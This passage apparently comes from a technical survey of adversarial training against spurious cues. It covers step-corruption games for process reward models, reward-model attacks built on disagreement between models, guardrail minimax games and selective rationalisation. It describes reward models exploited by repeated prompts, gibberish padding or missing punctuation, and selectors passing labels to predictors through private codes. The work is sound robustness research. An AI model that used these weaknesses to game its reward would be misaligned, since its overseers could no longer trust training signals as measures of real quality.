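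The extra layers helped more in some tests than in others. Without the multilayer part, the bias with BERT was 0.145, hardly worse than the full method's 0.137, but with RoBERTa it was 0.162. In a second test, predicting occupations from online biographies, the full method reduced BERT's gender bias from 0.135 to 0.101. Without the multilayer part, it fell only to 0.128.

It is less clear that the flags identify shortcuts. Yin and colleagues take the detectors' accuracy, above 79% with BERT before adversarial training, as a sign that the main model relies on shortcuts. But the main model is right about 77% of the time, so a detector that always answered "correct" would score about 77% too.

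## An adversary that makes near-matched counterparts of the target

An adversary that writes new examples does not need anyone to name the cue and label it in the training data, as an adversary that reads features usually does. It takes a real example of the target and alters it just enough to change its label, and the classifier has to tell the two versions apart. Cues that both versions share do not help the classifier, even if nobody has thought of them. The same is true of the film reviews that crowd workers edited for Kaushik and colleagues, but those edits do not change as the classifier improves. The adversary learns from every alteration that the classifier misses, so its later alterations concentrate on the classifier's current weaknesses.

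### Corrupting one step of a solution

Juneja and colleagues built a game of this kind between a checker and a generator. The checker is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The training data usually comes from people who mark the steps by hand, which is expensive. A cheaper method treats steps as correct if they lead to the right final answer, but wrong steps sometimes lead to it too.

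One round of the game runs as follows.

1. The generator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, receives a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it.
2. A program called the oracle compares the new step with the original and decides whether it is now false.
3. The checker, a model of the same size, sees the question, the solution so far and the new step, and accepts or rejects the step.
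4. Both players receive a payoff and adjust their parameters by reinforcement learning.

| New step | Checker's verdict | Generator's payoff | Checker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| False | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

When the new step is false, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the checker's payoff is always 1 minus twice the generator's. The bottom two rows make the full game general-sum, because the generator loses a point there whatever the checker does. This fixed penalty stops the generator from scoring by copying out a correct step that the checker wrongly rejects. It could do that in a zero-sum game, where it would gain from every mistake the checker makes.

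The penalty also means that the generator is never rewarded for finding correct steps that the checker wrongly rejects, such as unusual but valid arguments, so the game does not directly reduce false alarms. A correct step earns the generator −1 and a false one earns 0 or +1, so it is always better off producing a false step. A checker trained only on the generator's steps could therefore reject everything and nearly always be right. Juneja and colleagues prevent this by taking half of the checker's training steps unchanged from the reference solutions.

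A generative adversarial network ideally ends with a discriminator that can only guess, because the generated samples have the same distribution as the real ones. This game can't end that way if the oracle works. A false step differs from a correct one by definition, so a good enough checker could always tell them apart, and the generator would get 0 every time. The checker learns from the game only while it makes mistakes that the generator can find.

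A problem about a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 shows how the alterations developed. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2.

- After 500 training steps, the generator simply miscounted, claiming that the die had three odd faces instead of two.
- After 1,000 steps, it doubled every number after an odd roll, which looks fine unless one rereads the question.
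- After 3,000 steps, it worked out both cases correctly, with probabilities of 2/6 and 1/6, and then averaged them to get 1/4. But an odd first roll has a probability of only 1/3, so the right answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

The oracle that labels these steps uses fixed rules and no large language model. It first tests whether the new step is a near match. The step must be between half and twice as long as the original, with a normalised edit distance of at most 0.35 and a similarity in meaning between 0.5 and 0.9, where 1 is identical. The oracle then checks for errors. If it can translate both steps into algebra, it tests whether the expressions are equal and evaluates them at sample points. It also checks for division by zero, inconsistent units, variables whose meaning has changed and theorems whose preconditions do not hold.

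In the die example, the last two alterations replace nearly all of the original wording. They seem unlikely to meet the limit on edit distance, so the generator's output may be less closely matched to the original than the rules require.

### Gains, and errors that still pass

Juneja and colleagues tested the checker by using it to guide other language models as they solved problems. The models had up to five attempts at each step. The strongest trained baseline was ReST-MCTS, which uses tree search to collect training steps for its checker. The table shows accuracy averaged over four solver models.

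| Benchmark | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial checker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3% | 88.4% | −0.9 |
| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% | +5.2 |
| AIME25 | 83.9% | 86.4% | +2.5 |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% | +1.6 |

Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points and a maximum of 5.3 on JEEBench, but their detailed results support smaller figures. The plain average of the 20 differences is 2.3 points, and the largest gain is on OlympiadBench. In an earlier draft of the same passage, printed in an appendix, they also name OlympiadBench as the benchmark with the largest gain.

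The game brought no gain on MATH500, which comes from the same collection as the training problems. All the gains were on less familiar problems. We would expect this pattern if the fixed data already covered the usual errors and the generator added unusual ones.

The checker helped more when it supplied rewards for training another model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 58.6% on JEEBench when trained with the adversarial checker, 51.6% with the ReST-MCTS checker and 48.2% with rewards for correct final answers only. Supplying rewards is a more demanding use, because a model trained on a checker's scores can learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. On SciBench, which contains university science problems, the adversarial checker beat ReST-MCTS by only 1.2 to 1.7 points. With the smallest solver it scored 43.2%, while a prompting method with no trained checker scored 47.6%.

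Replacing both 8-billion-parameter models with 13-billion-parameter ones raised accuracy by about 3.8 points, and the larger generator accounted for more of this gain than the larger checker. Size wasn't the only difference, because the 13-billion-parameter models belong to an older family (Llama 2 instead of Llama 3.1). Still, it makes sense that a more capable generator would expose the checker to a wider range of errors.

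The errors that the checker still misses fit this explanation. It often accepts a theorem used without its preconditions. In one case, a solver applied the alternating series test to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The test requires the sign to change from each term to the next, but here the signs come in blocks of three negative terms, five positive, seven negative and so on. In another case, a solver applied Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function, to x/(1+x²), which is concave only up to √3, although the variables in the problem could be larger. The conclusion was true, since x/(1+x²) never exceeds ½, but the argument was invalid. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator has trouble producing errors of this kind, which would have left the checker few examples to learn from.

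### Finding bad answers through disagreement

A step in a mathematical solution has a reference to compare it with, but most answers from a chatbot do not. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement between two reward models instead. Their generator is a language model that writes an answer a to a prompt q and receives the reward

$$R_1(q,a)-\lambda R_2(q,a)\qquad\text{if } R_1(q,a)>T(q).$$

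R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second model, and T(q) is the average score that the first model gives to ordinary answers. Any answer with R₁ at or below T(q) gets a lower reward than any answer with R₁ above it. The generator is therefore rewarded most for answers that the first model scores above average and the second scores very low.

The weight λ, between 8 and 12 in the experiments, makes a low score from the second model count for more than a high score from the first. Otherwise the generator could succeed with excellent answers if the two models disagreed only about how excellent they were. Bukharin and colleagues tested this using a larger reward model as the judge of true quality. They counted an attack as successful if the first model rated the answer above average and the judge rated it far below average. With unequal weights, 93% of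 attacks succeeded, compared with 16% with equal weights.

Training then proceeds in rounds. Bukharin and colleagues keep the generator's answers with unusually strong disagreement and pair each with an ordinary answer, which they label as the better one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded. This shows robustness to their own attack, but a more capable generator might still find attacks that work.

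The attacks revealed weaknesses in three leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to texts without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks on these models, respectively.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the new training raised the score only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The larger benefit was to other models trained on the rewards, which kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks being too similar.

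The generator writes these answers from scratch, so they are not near matches like the corrupted steps. A bad answer may differ from its ordinary partner in many ways, and the reward model can get the new pairs right by learning about one quirk, such as missing punctuation, without learning much about quality in general. When Juneja and colleagues adapted the method to solution steps, it averaged 76.1% with their largest solver, compared with about 83% for their own game. But they ran this comparison themselves and had to change the method and its training data to fit the task.

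### A generator that has to keep the label

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, reverse the generator's task. Their classifier is a guardrail, a small model that decides whether a message to or from a chatbot is harmful. The generator receives a text that already has a label and writes new texts that should keep it, in English, French, German or Spanish. The classifier thus learns which changes do not matter, as it would from invariance pairs. The objective is

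$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where x̃ is the new text and y the label of the original. The first term is the classifier's loss on the generated texts. The second keeps the generator, p_ω, close to its starting point, p_ref. Both players share a single objective, so this game is zero-sum.

The generator writes eight versions of each text. The versions that the classifier misclassifies are added to the training data with the original's label, and the classifier is retrained from scratch. The generator is then trained to prefer the misclassified versions over the correctly classified ones.

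The resulting classifier has 0.5 billion parameters. Its average F1 score over six English benchmarks was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard 3, a guardrail with 8 billion parameters. In German the scores were 71.9 and 61.3. It is unclear how much of this lead is due to the game. The classifier also started with about two million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. Only 13% of the texts from the first round of generation were in English, and the other languages improved markedly after that round. The additional French, German and Spanish text alone may explain much of the improvement.

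The XSTest benchmark bears directly on spurious cues because it contains safe requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The new classifier scored 82.3 on it in English, compared with 88.4 for LlamaGuard 3, although Deng and colleagues had removed some of the harmful examples dominated by particular words to discourage the classifier from relying on keywords.

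### Counterparts made without a game

Fixed counterparts can also work well. Srivastava and colleagues made pairs by improving or damaging one quality of an answer, and also used pairs labelled as ties. Together, these pairs gave these results for a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2.

| Training data | RewardBench average | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
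| With answers borrowed from other prompts | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| With one quality changed, plus ties | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The 6.6-point gain is much larger than the 0.7 points Bukharin and colleagues gained on the same benchmark, although the two studies used different base models and data. Srivastava and colleagues also tested 23 kinds of rewording that should not affect a reward model's preferences, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, and their model did best on 21 of them.

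After generating the pairs, they kept only those that an ordinary reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. This amounts to one round of adversarial selection, with a filter in place of a trained generator.

Surner and colleagues use a small, fixed set of invariance pairs. Each iteration of their training has two steps.

1. They calculate how much each feature contributes to the score of each class, and change the network so that these contributions match within a pair. A second term keeps examples with different labels apart.
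2. They measure how often the predicted class differs within a pair. If this happens too often, they shrink the gradient of the ordinary classification loss to a fraction α of the length of the correction's gradient.

Because α is below 1, a small enough classification step cannot undo the correction. The table shows accuracy on the Colored MNIST test set and worst-group accuracy on two other datasets. In CelebA, the classifier must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious cue is gender.

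| Number of pairs | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 16.1% | 37.9% | 47.8% |
| 40 | 67.6% | 83.9% | 67.5% |
| 124 | 71.2% | 86.3% | 66.8% |
| 1,208 | 72.8% | 87.0% | 74.7% |

Forty pairs were enough for most of the improvement, but only when Surner and colleagues rescaled the classification gradient. Without rescaling, training with the pairs gave an accuracy of 10.2% on Colored MNIST and 33.1% on Waterbirds-100, worse than ordinary training. The improvement on Colored MNIST is also somewhat overstated, because they chose the settings using held-out data from the test environment, where the colours are reversed. In one of their comparisons, accuracy ranged from about 15% to 69% depending on the settings.

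To make invariance pairs, someone must know the cue and be able to change it. A generator that changes the label requires neither, but a person or program must then determine the correct label of each example it produces.

### When the label has not really changed

Errors in these labels do more damage in a game than in a fixed dataset, because a mislabelled example looks like a mistake by the classifier. Suppose the generator alters 100 steps and the oracle labels them all false, but 10 are still correct. The checker rejects 80% of the false steps and accepts 90% of the correct ones.

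- Of the 90 false steps, 18 pass.
- Of the 10 correct steps, 9 pass.

A third of the generator's apparent successes are mislabelled, although only a tenth of its output is. If the checker improves and rejects 95% of the false steps, only 4.5 of them pass on average, and the mislabelled share rises to two thirds. As the checker improves, then, a larger share of its penalties is for correct judgments. The generator earns +1 for each of these mislabelled steps, so it has a reason to learn how to fool the oracle instead of the checker.

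The oracle of Juneja and colleagues tests a step partly by comparing it with the reference solution, and a true statement may fail that comparison just because it differs from the reference. They do not report how often the oracle is wrong.

Labelling by hand can also introduce errors. In their comment on the series with the blocks of signs, Juneja and colleagues wrongly write that it converges conditionally. The series diverges because each block of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2, so the running total keeps rising and falling by that amount.

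In the guardrail game, the payoffs reward the generator for changing a text's true label. If it turns a threat into a harmless message, the classifier correctly calls the message safe, but this counts as a mistake because the original was harmful. The harmless message may then enter the training data as an example of harm. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by using separate instructions for safe and harmful texts and by filtering the data, and the penalty for moving away from p_ref also helps. But the objective has no equivalent of the −1 that Juneja and colleagues' generator receives when it fails at its task.

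Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models indicates a bad answer. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.05). Among the generator's answers, where disagreement was much stronger, the correlation was −0.70, which supports their decision to use only extreme cases. But for two of the three leading reward models, human judges did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks. The method also cannot find a weakness that both reward models share, because they will not disagree about it.

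Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, explicitly require a valid label, so an answer counts as a failure of the reward model only if it is unambiguously good or bad and the score contradicts this. To find good answers with low scores, they start from a language model that normally writes good ones. At each point in the text, they consider only the model's most likely next words and choose mainly those that lower the reward most. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a model trained on flipped preferences and choose mainly the likely words that raise the reward most.

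Pathmanathan and Huang used two outside language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, to estimate how often the generated answers belonged to the intended class. They then trained a new reward model on the failures without having people check the labels. On average, the new model was more robust to padding, misspellings and other superficial changes. They suggest collecting human judgements on the generated answers as a further safeguard.

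### Giveaways in the counterparts

Even when the labels are correct, the adversary may introduce a new spurious cue, a trait that is common in the altered examples and rare in the originals. The classifier has to separate near-matched pairs by some difference between the two versions, and it can use this one. If a certain phrase appears in 90% of altered steps and only 10% of original steps, the classifier can be right 90% of the time on a balanced mixture by looking for the phrase, without following the argument.

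The checker's correct examples come from reference solutions, while a language model writes the corrupted steps, so the checker could tell them apart by writing style. Unlike a fixed dataset, the game can counter this. Once the checker has learned a stylistic cue, the generator's payoff falls when its steps contain that cue. Training then pushes the generator to remove it, though the generator may not be able to.

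In the benchmark tests, language models wrote both the correct and the false steps, so a checker that simply rejected machine-written text would have been useless. The checker helped, so it must have learned more than that, though style may still affect its judgements.

Adversarial imitation learning provides further evidence of how adversarial training treats irrelevant differences. In this method, a program called a policy learns to imitate an expert, for example in controlling a simulated robot. A discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy earns rewards when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, argue that the discriminator will use any easily detected difference, including irrelevant ones. They also cite work by Zolna and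 colleagues on discriminators that overfit to visual features unrelated to the task.

They illustrate the danger with a camera operator who gets feedback from a classifier of cows and camels. If the background is easier to classify than the animal, the operator may end up filming scenery. Similarly, a policy may learn to reproduce an irrelevant detail of the expert's recordings instead of the skill. In the step game, a generator might learn to imitate the style of the reference solutions while its errors stay crude.

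Ovinnikov and Buhmann's remedy is to penalise the discriminator for relying on features whose relation to the label changes between settings, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation. They tested it on four simulated robots. The table shows the total reward, and the spread in the first row indicates how noisy the results are.

| Robot | Ordinary discriminator | With invariance penalty | Expert |
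|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,163 ± 1,835 | 4,291 ± 1,243 | 4,304 |
| Half-cheetah | 942 | 2,353 | 9,018 |
| Hopper | 3,080 | 3,316 | 1,710 |
| Walker | 3,129 | 3,705 | 3,985 |

The penalty helped on all four, but this is only indirect evidence about giveaways. A different penalty, with no connection to changing settings, also raised the reward for the ant to 3,292 and for the half-cheetah to 1,983, so some of the benefit may come simply from restraining the discriminator. Results were mixed in a simpler navigation task, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the effect as consistent. With two discriminator updates per round, the best penalised version scored −27,169, worse than the ordinary version's −22,320. None of these experiments identifies an irrelevant difference that the discriminator used.

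Srivastava and colleagues test the problem more directly. When a language model makes an answer clearer, it may also make the answer longer, so length predicts which answer is better in the pairs meant to teach the reward model about clarity. To counter this, they add pairs labelled as ties, which have the same difference in length but no better answer. They tried several kinds of these pairs, and every kind gave better results than training without any.

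Their data also makes it harder to pick the winner by spotting which answer was rewritten. An improved answer beats its original and a damaged one loses to it, so rewritten text appears on both the winning and the losing side. The step game could have a similar balance if the generator also reworded correct steps without changing their meaning, and the checker were trained on these steps labeled as correct.

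Invariance pairs have a related weakness. Surner and colleagues used an image editor to change the apparent gender of people in CelebA photographs while keeping their hair colour. The edits left visible artefacts, and changing a person's gender realistically often means changing the hair as well. Training on a pair that differs in the hair makes the classifier ignore part of what it needs to recognise. Surner and colleagues consider such flaws the main obstacle to better results on this dataset, where their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 88.9% for a method with access to all the group labels.

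## An adversary that selects which part of the input the classifier sees

Selective rationalisation splits classification between two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, called the rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the method to make predictions easier to explain. Training needs only the usual labels, not examples of good rationales. If the selector picked only core features, the predictor could not use a spurious cue, because it would never receive one.

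In this basic version the two networks cooperate. The selector g turns a text x into a mask m of zeros and ones, the predictor f receives z = m ⊙ x, in which the unselected words are blank, and both minimise the same loss:

$$\min_{g,f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(z),y)\big]+\Omega(m).$$

The term Ω penalises selections that are too long or too fragmented. Each word is either selected or not, so ordinary gradients can't pass through the mask, and the selector has to learn from estimated gradients. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) identifies the most common way of estimating them as a source of slow and unstable training.

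### How cooperation goes wrong

The shared loss rewards the selector for picking any words that predict the label. Beer reviewers who like a beer's smell usually like its taste too, so the selector can pick a sentence about taste as the evidence for a smell rating.

The players may also settle on a spurious phrase when a better one is available. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, illustrate this with a text of two sentences, of which sentence 1 is the more informative. Both players receive the same payoff:

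| | Predictor has learned sentence 1 | Predictor has learned sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

Once the selector and predictor have both settled on sentence 2, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, though a worse one than settling on sentence 1. The worse equilibrium comes from the shape of the loss. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selector's probabilities. If the predictor always plays its best response, the selector faces the minimum of many linear functions, which is concave. A concave function on an interval has its minimum at an end, but the other end, here sentence 2, can also be a local minimum.

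In one test, researchers put a comma or a full stop at the start of beer reviews, and the choice of mark matched the label 80% of the time. When the task was to rate mouthfeel, the cooperative selector and predictor selected the first sentence in every test review, although human annotators had marked that sentence as relevant in only 0.2% of them. With a second predictor, which sees all the words with soft weights, they selected it in 29.6% of reviews.

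The other failure is that the selector and predictor can develop a private code. The selector reads the whole text, so it can infer the label and signal it through what it selects, for example by showing a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. The predictor is then right every time without reading any evidence. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, in noise-free classification, selecting a single feature per example can be enough to encode the label.

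*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) added an adversary against such codes, a complement predictor that classifies the text from the words the selector left out. The selector incurs a penalty unless the complement predictor does worse than the main one by a set margin. A selector that uses a code leaves all the real evidence for the complement predictor, so it incurs the penalty. In one test, the selector received a predicted label as an extra input, which makes it easy to encode the label. Adding the adversary reduced accuracy on the leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the main predictor's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. To keep training stable, the paper used accuracies instead of losses as rewards, because accuracies are bounded.

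However, this adversary is counterproductive against a spurious cue. The complement predictor can use the cue if the selector leaves it out, so the selector has to include it.

### An adversary that knows the environment

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, use an adversary that exposes spurious selections. Their training data comes from several environments, and two predictors read the same selection z. The environment-blind predictor f sees only z, while the environment-aware predictor f_e also sees which environment e the example came from. The game is

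$$\min_{g,f}\;\max_{f_e}\;L_{\text{blind}}+\lambda\,h\big(L_{\text{blind}}-L_{\text{aware}}\big),$$

where h is an increasing function, such as h(t) = t. The environment-aware predictor is the adversary, since it widens the gap by reducing its own loss. The selector has to find words that predict the label but leave the gap small.

To see why the gap matters, suppose both predictors are optimal. Their cross-entropy losses are then the conditional entropies H(y|z) and H(y|z,e), and the gap is

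$$H(y|z)-H(y|z,e)=I(y;e\,|\,z)\;\ge\;0.$$

It is zero exactly when, given the selection, the environment provides no further information about the label. A core feature meets this condition if it has the same relation to the label in every environment. A comma that indicates a positive review 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other does not, because an adversary that knows the environment also knows how reliable the comma is.

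In Colored MNIST, the selector could show the classifier either the colour or the shape. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Its blind loss is 0.423 and its aware loss is the average of 0.500 and 0.325, so the gap is only 0.010. The shape has no gap, but its loss is 0.562. With h(t) = t, the selector therefore chooses the shape only if λ exceeds 14. If it can also show both, λ must exceed 24 for it to choose the shape alone. A spurious cue that is equally strong in every training environment may leave no gap.

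In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues added punctuation to film reviews. The punctuation matched the label 90% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% and 30% of the time in the test data. The cooperative method selected the punctuation in 78% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy, while the invariant method never selected it and reached 87.1%. Chang and colleagues chose the settings for both methods on validation data in which the punctuation no longer predicted the label, so tuning the methods this way requires data where the cue fails.

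On beer reviews, the selections overlapped more with the sentences that people had marked as relevant. With 20 words per selection, the F1 score for this overlap rose from 12.3 to 53.5 for appearance, from 21.6 to 48.0 for mouthfeel and from 34.3 to 42.6 for aroma.

They also prove that the core feature is the best selection against the worst possible test environment. The theorem assumes that the relation between core feature and label never changes, that the predictor is powerful enough and that training reaches the global optimum. They train by alternating gradient descent and ascent, but the theorem does not show that this reaches the optimum.

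### Factual and counterfactual selectors

The same group had earlier designed a game against private codes, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). It looks for evidence for each class separately. For the positive class, three players take part:

- The factual selector picks words from positive reviews that should look like evidence for a positive label.
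- The counterfactual selector picks words from negative reviews that should look like evidence for a positive label too.
- The discriminator sees one of these selections and guesses which selector made it.

Both selectors are trained to make the discriminator answer "factual", so the counterfactual selector is the adversary, but it can only select words that occur in the review. If the factual selector picks a given word in a share r of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share o of negative ones, the counterfactual selector's best response is to pick it in a share min(r, o) of negative reviews. The negative class has its own two selectors and discriminator.

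A full stop occurs in nearly every review, so the counterfactual selector can perfectly copy a code based on full stops, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Suppose instead that the factual selector picks "excellent", which occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The counterfactual selector can select it in only 5% of negative reviews, so the discriminator can be right 62.5% of the time. The factual selector therefore does better with "excellent" than with full stops.

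The game discourages using uninformative words as a code for the label, but it doesn't discourage relying on cues that do predict the label in the training data. For example, a comma planted in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones would let the discriminator be right 80% of the time, so the game would favour the comma over the word "excellent".

The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class and that the selectors pick them independently, which is not true of real text. In tests on beer and hotel reviews, the method matched human annotations better than the cooperative version in five of six cases. The exception was beer aroma, where its F1 score was 40.1 and the cooperative version's was 57.3. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the annotated aroma passages often mix praise and criticism, while their method selects only one or the other.

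For stability, training alternates between the two classes' players, and the selectors' objectives use the discriminator's probability instead of its logarithm, because this converged well in practice. The discriminator still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is not zero-sum.

### A correlation that the selector creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how a code can arise from clean data. A pattern may be independent of the label in the full texts, but the predictor never sees the full texts. It sees what the selector g has picked, and

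$$P(y\,|\,z)=P(y)\quad\text{does not imply}\quad P(y\,|\,z,g)=P(y).$$

Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all of which contain both a full stop and a comma. Neither mark says anything about the label. Now let an untrained selector show one mark per review, with a slight accidental imbalance:

| | Shows the full stop | Shows the comma |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 60 | 40 |
| Negative reviews | 40 | 60 |

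The predictor learns that a full stop indicates a positive review with 60% probability. This rewards the selector for showing full stops in more of the positive reviews and commas in more of the negative ones, which strengthens the correlation. Eventually the predictor may classify all 200 reviews correctly, although the reviews have not changed.

Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each text, without rewarding it for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while a predictor trained on full texts scored only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment is weak evidence that the selector created the patterns. The first predictor did not generalise well to validation data, so it may have memorised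 the training fragments. The second may have scored badly because it was trained only on full texts.

### Attacking the predictor to find the code

Their remedy is an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor name a wrong class. In the example, it would show the full stop from a negative review, and the predictor would answer "positive". With n classes, the attacker a and the cooperating pair have these objectives:

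$$\min_{a}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(\tilde y,\,f(a(x))\big),\qquad \tilde y\neq y\ \text{chosen at random},$$

$$\min_{g,f}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,f(g(x))\big)\;+\;\min_{f}\;\mathrm{CE}\big((\tfrac1n,\dots,\tfrac1n),\,f(a(x))\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, and the uniform distribution stands for the base rates, since the classes are balanced. Training alternates between two updates:

1. The selector and attacker each pick words from the same texts. The predictor learns to give the correct label for the selector's words and the base rates for the attacker's words, and the selector learns to help it with the former. The attacker stays fixed.
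2. The selector and predictor stay fixed, and the attacker learns to pick words that lead to the wrong class.

The game is general-sum, because the attacker wants a confident wrong answer and the predictor aims for an undecided one.

One worry is that the attacker will also find genuine evidence, such as a word of praise in a negative review, and that the predictor will unlearn it. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens if a pattern occurs in a share P₁ of positive texts and P₀ of negative ones, and the selector and attacker always pick it. The predictor's best probability for "positive" is then

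$$1-\frac{P_0}{2(P_1+P_0)},$$

which is at least 0.75 whenever the pattern is at least as common in positive texts. Genuine evidence therefore survives.

The formula also implies that the attacker weakens the code but does not eliminate it. The full stop is equally common in both classes, so the predictor still answers "positive" with a probability of 0.75, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.29. A phrase ten times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones would give a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05, so the selector gains by switching to it, provided that the predictor has learned what the phrase means. The planted comma, at 80% and 20%, would give a probability of 0.90, so the attacker offers little protection against cues already in the data. Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they use a version of the beer reviews from which earlier researchers had removed the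 built-in correlations.

### Results by dataset

Liu and colleagues added the attacker to the basic cooperative method and to *FR* (2022), in which the selector and predictor share one encoder so that they use similar features. The table shows F1 scores for overlap with the correct rationales. The selectors picked about 10% of the words in the beer and hotel reviews and parts of a graph in the last two datasets.

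| Dataset | Basic method | With attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, feel in the mouth | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| BA2Motifs (graphs) | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
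| GOODMotif (graphs) | 43.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

Adding the attacker also improved results in every beer test with 20% or 30% of the words. Over all nine beer settings, the average gain was 4.4 points for the basic method and 3.0 for FR. With BERT as the encoder, FR gained between 2.4 and 7.2 points.

Gains in every row are unlikely to be pure luck, but the size of each gain is uncertain. The text results all come from a single random seed, so a gain of 0.2 points means little. Liu and colleagues ran the graph experiments with five seeds because training was less stable there. Each average gain in those experiments was smaller than the standard deviation of the method without the attacker.

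The attacks are better evidence for codes than the experiment with random fragments. They succeeded very often on the beer reviews against a predictor that had not trained on the attacker's words. With that training, the success rate was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. However, that predictor had trained against this same attacker, and a new one might find other weaknesses.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) uses a similar game, in which the predictor may also decline to answer. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) summarises the guarantee: if the predictor is nearly always right with a helpful selector and almost never wrong with an optimal hostile one, the helpful selector's features determine the label on almost all of the data. We can therefore infer the quality of a selection from measured error rates, but only if the hostile selector is strong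 enough to find the predictor's weaknesses.

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid codes and interlocking by training the classifier on full texts and using the selections only to explain its predictions. But the classifier then sees every word again, including the spurious ones.

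## An adversary that reweights the data, and games between environments

An adversary can also leave the examples as they are and change only how much each one counts toward the loss. Suppose a bird classifier relies on the background. Its loss is high on waterbirds photographed over land, but such photographs are rare, so they hardly affect the average loss. If the adversary shifts enough weight onto them, a classifier that relies on the background has a high weighted loss.

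### Weights over known groups

In group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, someone first sorts the training data into m groups, usually one for each combination of label and cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted the method to large neural networks. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists uses in healthcare, recommendation systems and language processing. If L_g(θ) is the classifier's average loss on group g, the game is

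$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1.$$

The sum is linear in the weights q, so the adversary's best response is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The classifier therefore minimises its worst-group loss.

An earlier algorithm jumped straight to the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their adversary moves gradually. We can derive its update by letting it choose new weights q′ that raise the loss but stay close to the old weights q:

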